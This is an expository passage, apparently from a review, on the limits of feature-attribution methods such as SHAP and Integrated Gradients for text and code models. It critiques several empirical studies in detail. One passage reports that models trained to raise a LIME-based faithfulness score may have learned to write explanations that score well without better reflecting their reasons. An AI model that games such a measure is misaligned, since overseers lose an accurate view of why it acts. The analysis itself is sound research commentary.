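Some conclusions do not follow from attribution scores even when the scores are calculated perfectly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved this for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function.

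The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood, and that the family of possible models includes piecewise linear functions with a few pieces. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition.

Two invented models each take one input x, with a baseline of 0 and a real value of 1. The first is f(x) = x. The output of the second rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls to 1 as x goes from ½ to 1. Both outputs increase by 1 between the baseline and the real input, so any complete method gives x a score of 1 in both cases. The score therefore can't distinguish the two models, even though raising x slightly above 1 increases the first output and, if the second line continues, decreases the second.

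Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any two kinds of local behaviour. An analyst who sees only the scores therefore can't guarantee a better result than guessing. In symbols,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of reporting it absent when it is absent. Both are calculated for the least favourable model. Someone who ignores the attribution scores and says "present" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which already reaches the limit.

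A positive score therefore does not guarantee that strengthening a feature would raise the output, nor does a zero score guarantee that changing it would have no effect. This is a worst-case result, so the scores may still be informative about trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether they are, using networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

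Despite the theorem, completeness still holds, so the scores still validly divide the change in output from the baseline. The gradient reliably describes the effect of a small enough change, and most methods work on linear models. An analyst can also test the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the output. In one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, about 20,000 evaluations can detect with over 90% probability whether a model responds to changes in ten pixels, if its output can't change too abruptly.

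The theorem applies to token embeddings, which vary continuously, but not directly to prompt units that are either present or absent. A similar problem still arises for these units. In the example of the two mentions of a fact, Shapley values of ½ each were consistent with three different situations.

Nguyen notes that the theorem does not cover Integrated Gradients on mixture-of-experts models, where its scores do not sum as completeness requires. This removes a premise of the proof but does not make the scores more reliable. The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as showing that no method can satisfy a short list of desirable properties at once.

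### Disagreement and randomised weights

According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because some, such as leave-one-out and Shapley values, measure different things.

When two attribution methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both explain the same score and use the same units, then that they treat absent units in the same way. Rerunning each method with more samples or steps then shows how much of the difference is approximation error. Any disagreement that remains comes from the methods themselves. Agreement also needs checking, because two methods that use the same unsuitable baseline can make the same mistake.

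According to Sarpong and Commey, Tomsett and colleagues found that popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly with one another, and that the attribution method that scores best on one often scores worst on another. A good score on a single measure is therefore not enough to show that an attribution is faithful.

Another check, which takes less computation and which Sarpong and Commey attribute to Adebayo and colleagues, replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer. The scores should change substantially. If the same function names in a prompt still score highly, the scores depend on the text and not on anything the model learned. Two methods for image networks, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the check, while gradients and Integrated Gradients passed. Passing shows that the scores depend on the trained weights, but not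 that they are correct.

Another approach is to build a case with a known answer. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues in which researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that always goes with one label, confirm that the trained model uses it, and then check whether an attribution method ranks it near the top. HETA's test with an irrelevant story lacked the confirmation step. Two language models marked the evidence for each answer, which shows where the answer is in the text but not what the model under study used. FeatureSHAP's test with inserted sentences included that step.

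### Stronger tests for code

An analyst can edit a program in ways that keep the text natural and have known consequences. The analyst can use the attribution scores to predict the effect of an edit, then make the edit and compare the result with the prediction. These tests also work when the interface returns no probabilities, if the analyst samples several outputs.

**Renaming a variable consistently** can show whether the model relied on the name's meaning. Suppose a prompt contains the function `mean_price`, and its variable `total` gets a high score. The analyst replaces `total` with `v1` throughout the prompt and the stored output, which doesn't change what the code does. If the model relied on the meaning of `total`, the output should become less likely. If the probability barely changes, the high score may reflect the fact that deleting `total` breaks the function. Renaming `total`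 to a near-synonym such as `subtotal` provides a comparison, because it changes the tokens but keeps most of the meaning.

One test is to reorder independent statements. Two assignments that don't use each other's results can swap places without affecting the program. If the output's probability stays about the same, each score should usually move with its statement. If the high score stays in the first position, the method may be responding to position. The model may also be sensitive to order, so the analyst should remove each statement in both versions and check whether its effect on the output's probability moved with it.

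An analyst can test an attribution by changing one requirement in the prompt and running the programs the model writes. Suppose the earlier request to add up prices above 100 includes the sentence "Include prices of exactly 100." If that sentence has a high score for the operator `>=`, changing "Include" to "Exclude" should change the operator. The analyst samples 20 programs from each version of the prompt and runs them on a list that contains 100. If 19 programs from the original prompt count the 100 and only 2 from the changed prompt do, the result supports the attribution. If 18 from the changed prompt still count it, the model is not following the sentence, even if deleting it greatly lowers the original program's probability. As a control, changing "Use a single expression" to "Use a loop" should alter the form of the programs but not their results.

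The third test regenerates the output, so its result can conflict with a score based on rescoring without proving that score wrong. Programmers can use it to check whether the attribution is a useful guide to editing the prompt. In the first two tests, a new name or order can change the tokenization, which can itself affect the output. Trying several neutral edits of the same kind shows how much variation to expect.

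### What a report of attributions should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies in general. Adapted to generated text and code, it requires a report to state:

- the model and its version, the full prompt including any system text, and the exact output, with the sampling settings that produced it
- the target score, what stayed fixed and which tokens were eligible for credit
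- the units, how the software chose them, and whether it dropped signs, rescaled scores or added them up
- the removal operation or baseline, with an example of what the model received
- the method's settings, such as the number of samples or steps and the kernel width, and how much the scores varied between random seeds
- which properties the method guarantees, and how far the scores are from adding up if they should
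- for a surrogate, its error on combinations it was not fitted to and on the full prompt
- at least one faithfulness test, how it removed text, and the result for random scores
- a stability check, and whether the scores changed when the weights were random
- known weaknesses that apply to this prompt, such as repeated facts, code that works only as a whole, or an answer the model may know from memory
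- for code, which edits the analyst made to check the scores, how many programs the model generated, and which tests they passed

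## What attributions have shown about text and code models

Researchers have used attribution to study whether a model's answer and its explanation depend on the same words, how much of a prompt a model needs, and whether code models rely on the words that matter to programmers. Few of these researchers ran all the checks listed above, and several drew stronger conclusions than their results support.

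### A model's answer and its explanation

Admoni and colleagues asked two Llama models multiple-choice questions and had each model write five explanations of each answer. They scored the words of the question for their effect on the answer and for their effect on an explanation, then measured the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. In one example, a model chose "windy" in a question about sails. The scores for that answer had a correlation of 0.25 with the scores for an explanation that wind fills sails, and 0.08 with the scores for one that stressed calm seas.

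Admoni and colleagues conclude that explanations often draw on different parts of the question than the answers do. The average correlation between the attributions for answers and explanations was 0.11 to 0.22 with LIME and 0.39 to 0.46 with Integrated Gradients, depending on the model and the dataset. It was almost the same for right and wrong answers.

Noise could account for much of the gap, especially with LIME. If two LIME runs on the same answer had a correlation of only 0.4, even an explanation that relied on exactly the same words would not be expected to score higher. The attributions can also differ for legitimate reasons. An explanation can run to 400 tokens and may discuss the rejected options, so it depends on more of the question. The answer is also in the model's context when it writes the explanation, so a word that influenced the explanation only through the answer receives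 little attribution, like the naming instruction in the `total` example.

The two attribution methods also disagreed about which explanations were best. Across 10,880 questions, they picked the same best explanation out of five about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings would agree this much on average, though Admoni and colleagues call the agreement moderate.

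Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer explanations with higher correlations. For the larger model on one dataset, this raised the average LIME correlation from 0.18 to 0.21. The gains mostly disappeared when measured with a different attribution method from the one used in training, so the model may have learned to write explanations that score well with LIME rather than ones that better reflect its reasons. Admoni and colleagues reply that a second similarity measure also improved without being a training target, but that measure uses the same LIME scores. On a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation for the worst explanations barely changed, from 0.1083 to 0.1087.

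### Cutting a prompt down to its highest-scoring words

If attribution scores identify the words a model needs, the model should do almost as well without the others. *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five models, from Llama 3 8B to OpenAI's o3-mini, by keeping only the highest-scoring 80%, 60% or 50% of each prompt's tokens, in their original order. The scores were computed on a much smaller model, a BERT with 110 million parameters, using two methods, DecompX (described earlier) and GlobEnc, which combines attention weights with the sizes of the vectors they act on.

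The results depended heavily on the task. When models kept only the half of the tokens that GlobEnc ranked highest, their accuracy at classifying sentiment fell by at most about three points. Accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points on commonsense questions across both methods, and by 43 to 69 points on mathematics. Removing just the fifth of the tokens that GlobEnc ranked lowest reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy on mathematics from 79% to 50%.

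For comparison, Raiyan and colleagues also kept random tokens and the lowest-scoring tokens. The table shows o3-mini's accuracy when given half of each prompt. With the full prompt, its accuracy was about 96% on both tasks.

| Tokens kept | Sentiment, GlobEnc | Sentiment, DecompX | Mathematics, GlobEnc | Mathematics, DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring half | 93% | 64% | 33% | 53% |
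| Random half | 89% | 89% | 6% | 1% |
| Lowest-scoring half | 63% | 70% | 1% | 1% |

For sentiment, the tokens that DecompX ranked highest were less useful to o3-mini than either random tokens or the tokens DecompX ranked lowest. GlobEnc beat chance by only four points, so most of the apparent success comes from the task being easy. For mathematics, both methods found some of the tokens the model needed, but not enough.

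Raiyan and colleagues suspect that the models do well on incomplete prompts partly because they saw the test questions in training. The researchers also list other explanations, including general knowledge and clues in the remaining words, but their experiments can't separate the effects of the explanations.

They explain the collapse in mathematics with a bound on the harm from deleting q tokens:

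increase in loss ≤ C × (sum of the deleted tokens' scores) + (γ / 2) × q × (q − 1)

C converts a score into a loss, and γ is the largest extra harm that two deletions can cause together. Deleting the lowest-scoring tokens keeps the first term small. The second term depends only on the number of pairs, which rises from 45 for ten deletions to 190 for twenty. γ should be large for mathematics, because a number in a word problem is useless without the words that say what to do with it.

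The bound assumes that a token's score limits the harm of deleting it, but here the scores come from BERT and the harm occurs in another model. Raiyan and colleagues also did not estimate C or γ. The bound is therefore a plausible but unmeasured explanation of the failure. They did not test code, where a missing name or operator can matter as much as a missing number.

### Comparing models with programmers on coding tasks

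Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Is Model Attention Aligned with Human Attention?*, compared five models with programmers on the 164 Python tasks in HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark. Two programmers marked the words they considered important in each task description. The researchers scored the same words with twelve methods, six based on attention weights, four on gradients and two on perturbation (changing the input). The perturbation methods were SHAP, which deletes words, and BERT masking, which replaces each word with one that BERT predicts and compares the resulting program with the original.

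The perturbation methods matched the programmers' choices most closely. Their five highest-scoring words covered 9% to 14% of the words the programmers had marked, compared with at most about 5% for the other ten methods. Even the top 20 words covered less than half of the marked words, and Kou and colleagues concluded that models and programmers consistently attend to different words.

The final version of the study, *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023), came out in 2024 with GPT-4 and 974 more tasks. It reports the same misalignment but a different order of methods. The table gives the average F1 score for the five open models, which combines the share of selected words that the programmers had marked (precision) with the share of marked words that the method selected (recall):

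| Method | Top 5 words | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT masking | 45.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |
| Gradient × input, while writing code | 38.3% | 47.9% | 49.2% |
| Attention in the last layer, while writing code | 30.9% | 47.2% | 51.4% |
| SHAP | 30.6% | 41.5% | 48.0% |

The earlier conclusion that perturbation methods agree best with people now holds only for BERT masking. SHAP's precision was about 33% whether it selected five, ten or twenty words. If its ranking were related to the programmers' choices, precision should be higher for the top-ranked words, so in this respect the ranking looks close to random. Sampling noise may be the reason, because the researchers used only 50 perturbations per explanation.

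The last column is also weak evidence about misalignment. The average task has about 30 words, and the programmers marked seven of them. A method that selects 20 words can get at most seven right, which limits its F1 score to about 52%. BERT masking had already reached that level.

GPT-4 agreed least with the programmers under BERT masking, and Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models may have developed their own way of reasoning about tasks. A simpler explanation is that a strong model often writes much the same program despite one odd word. The score then reflects small variations in the code, so its ranking of the words isn't very informative.

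Kou and colleagues also examined 211 incorrect programs, 172 from the open model CodeGen and 39 from GPT-4, and concluded that attention patterns could explain 57 of the errors (27%). But in 25 of these 57, the model gave the right word a high score and still misused it. For example, when asked for the nth Bell number, CodeGen wrote a function for factorials, although "bell" was among the highest-scoring words. In the other 32 (15% of all the errors), an important word had a low score. The researchers did not check how often important words also score low when the program is correct, so low scores may not distinguish incorrect programs from correct ones. Only three of GPT-4's 39 errors fitted any of the patterns.

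Twenty-two students rated how well the highlighting in task descriptions matched their own attention. SHAP averaged 5.1 out of 7, ahead of gradients (4.6) and attention weights (3.6), although it ranked behind gradients in the overlap measurements. Both these ratings and the favourable survey in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* measure plausibility.

### Where programmers look when they summarise code

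Marked words show what people say is important. In *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024) instead tracked the eye movements of 27 programmers reading and summarising 68 Java methods. They then used SHAP to score the same code for six language-model setups, including GPT-4, StarCoder and Code Llama.

For any pairing of a model with a measure of human gaze, at most 22% of the Java methods showed a significant correlation, positive or negative, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Between two models, 85% of the methods showed a significant correlation. Models relied more than people on comments, literals and return values, and less on method calls.

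Li and colleagues report that the significant correlations were mostly near 0.5 or −0.5 and rarely in between, and infer that the relationship varies from one Java method to another. But a weak correlation can't be significant in a short piece of code. With 16 code elements, it has to reach about 0.5 or −0.5 to be significant. The gap may therefore come from discarding the nonsignificant correlations.

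Averaging token scores could also hide a real relationship between the scores and programmers' gaze. A model often splits a long name into several tokens, and Li and colleagues gave the name the average of its tokens' scores. But a programmer may need several glances to read a long name, and the gaze measure counts them all. Adding up the token scores would have made the comparison fairer.

Gaze reflects effort as well as importance. A programmer may look for a long time at a confusing expression that contributes nothing to the summary, and only briefly at an informative method name.

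### Which kinds of code tokens score highly

Khati and colleagues used their CodeQ framework, which groups tokens by syntax, to look for patterns across thousands of predictions. For a small Python model, they counted how often tokens from each category supported a prediction. In one set of prompts, structural tokens did so about 69,000 times, conditionals 328 times and loops 261 times. Khati and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on shallow syntax than on program logic.

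These counts were not divided by how often each category occurs in the prompts. Structural tokens are in every program, while many programs contain no loop, so the counts would differ greatly even if the model had no preference. The probabilities in the same results show the opposite pattern, with a median of 0.092 for loops, 0.070 for conditionals and 0.064 for structural tokens. The largest category, with 180,000 appearances, was "errors", which seems to contain code that the parser could not interpret.

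CodeQ's results for a second model, BART-large, are easier to accept. When BART-large wrote tests for Java code, the method under test had the most influence (average probability 0.50), followed by method signatures (0.22).

Khati and colleagues also asked 37 people which tokens were responsible for ten predictions. They measured agreement by dividing the number of tokens that both the person and CodeQ chose by the number that either chose. Agreement was 0.074 for Python completions and 0.306 for Java tests. For comparison, two lists of five tokens with one in common would score 0.11. Eight of the ten predictions were wrong, so participants mostly had to guess why a model had made a mistake.

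*On the Reliability and Explainability of Language Models for Program Generation* (2023) reports that identifiers and keywords consistently get higher importance scores than other tokens. This is plausible because names carry much of a program's meaning, but one would expect the same result from any working code model.

Pendyala and Thakur (2025), in *Performance and Interpretability Analysis of Code Generation Large Language Models*, covered the most models. They tested 15 open models on translating code between languages and writing it from requirements, using tasks from Rosetta Code, a collection of the same programs in many languages. Using feature ablation (another name for leave-one-out) and Shapley value sampling, they found that the models were sensitive to particular parts of the prompt. This finding alone doesn't show which models are better, because models should be sensitive to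 requirements but not to irrelevant phrases.

### Why a mismatch with people proves little

Suppose a prompt contains the header `def max_element(numbers):` and the sentence "Return the largest element." A programmer would mark "largest" as essential. The function's name gives the same information, however, so deleting "largest" may barely change the model's output. The attribution method then correctly gives the word a low score, which differs from the programmer's judgment even though the generated program is correct.

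In other cases, a mismatch reveals a fault in the model. One of Kou and colleagues' tasks asked for code that matches an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s, but CodeGen's code required at least one "b". The phrase "zero or more" scored low, which was accurate if the model had ignored it.

The method can also be wrong, as SHAP may have been with 50 samples. Comparing scores with human choices can't distinguish these three cases, but changing the word can help. If replacing "largest" with "smallest" makes the model write a different function, the model does use that word, even if deleting it has no effect.

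The human choices are not a fixed standard either. In the larger study by Kou and colleagues, the two programmers' agreement was about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Agreement with people is not associated with better results either. GPT-4 solved 67% of the tasks and CodeGen 24%, but GPT-4 agreed less with the programmers under BERT masking. Li and colleagues found no significant link between a model's agreement with human gaze and the quality of its summaries. The first study by Kou and colleagues found no correlation between agreement and accuracy, though with five models an exact test would detect only a perfect rank correlation. A model can also succeed without the evidence a person would use, as the LSTM did when it chose singular verbs by default.

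### Security flaws and outdated API calls

Recent work has begun to look for the parts of a prompt that lead to insecure code. *The Language of Security* (2026) creates variants of security-related coding prompts, each missing exactly one grammatical constituent, such as a phrase, and examines how the removal affects the security of the code that open models write. This is leave-one-out with regeneration, using security instead of similarity as the value function.

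An experiment that removes a phrase from a prompt to test its effect on code security needs neutral edits as a control. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers three models and five programming languages, reports that changing a single character in a prompt can turn secure code into vulnerable code. If removing "from a web form" makes a program insecure, the cause may therefore be the missing information or just the change to the prompt.

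The same study tried to predict vulnerabilities from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.75 for flaws in handling untrusted input and 0.67 for unsafe default settings. The researchers suggest that models settle the structure of the code before they start writing and make single-word choices later. If so, attributing an unsafe default means explaining the token where the model chose it. But the difference between the scores is modest, and the model may not use the information that researchers can read from its internal state.

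*Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that vulnerabilities became more common as prompts became less clear, complete and consistent. It compared whole prompts, so it doesn't show which sentence caused a given vulnerability.

A related problem is code that uses an outdated programming interface (API). *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) gave models a description of an API update and asked for code that used it. The models ignored the update in 195 cases. In 781 others, they adopted it at least partly, but the code failed to run, for example because of wrong parameters. This was not an attribution study, but it shows a limit on what attribution scores can tell us. In most of these failures, the description probably influenced the code and would deserve a high score, even though the model may not have understood it.

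### From small open models to those of late 2026

Most of the models in these studies are small, old or both:

| Study | Models | Parameters | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admoni and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 8 and 3 billion | 2024 |
| Raiyan and colleagues, scores | BERT | 110 million | 2018 |
| Raiyan and colleagues, answers | Llama 3, GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, o3-mini | 8 and 70 billion for Llama, others undisclosed | 2022–2025 |
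| Kou and colleagues | CodeGen, GPT-J, three other open models and GPT-4 | 1.3 to 6.7 billion, GPT-4 undisclosed | 2021–2023 |
| Li and colleagues | NeuralCodeSum, Code Llama, StarCoder, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | up to 15.5 billion for open models | 2020–2023 |
| Khati and colleagues | codeparrot-small, BART-large | 110 and 400 million | 2019–2021 |
| Pendyala and Thakur | Code Llama, Granite Code, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, Yi-Coder and 11 others | various | 2023–2024 for those four |

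The newest model covered here, o3-mini, dates from January 2025. The open models in Kou and colleagues' study solved between 4% and 24% of the tasks, so their attributions mostly describe failed attempts at short exercises. The strongest models of late 2026 solve such exercises routinely and work on whole repositories. Attention patterns could explain 27% of errors in the older work, but only 8% for GPT-4, and percentages like these should not be applied to the late-2026 models.

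Results about the methods carry over better, because they don't depend on how capable the model is. For any model, raw counts will favour common tokens, and two random rankings of five explanations will agree on the best one 20% of the time. The studies also show, for example, that a model can write good summaries while its SHAP scores bear little relation to where programmers look.

Researchers often choose small models because they need access to the models' internals. Khati and colleagues had to retrain theirs and run each analysis 30 times. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) presents a tool that shows a code model's confidence, alternative tokens and attention as the model writes, but the tool needs token probabilities and attention weights, which limits its use with closed models. Many of the leading models of late 2026 don't expose gradients either, so outside analysts can only change the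 prompt and compare the outputs.

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate text before the final program, and companies often hide some or all of it. When they do, an outside analyst can't rescore the program properly, even if the interface returns probabilities, because part of the prefix is missing.

An open model's attribution scores could be used in place of a closed model's. Li and colleagues found some support for this. GPT-4's SHAP scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with Code Llama's on the Java methods where the correlation was significant. But GPT-4's scores also had a correlation of 0.55 with those of NeuralCodeSum, a much older model that wrote clearly worse summaries, so models with very different abilities can have similar scores. A developer can use an open model's scores to decide which phrase of a prompt to edit first, but has to test the edit on the closed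 model to learn whether it changes the output.
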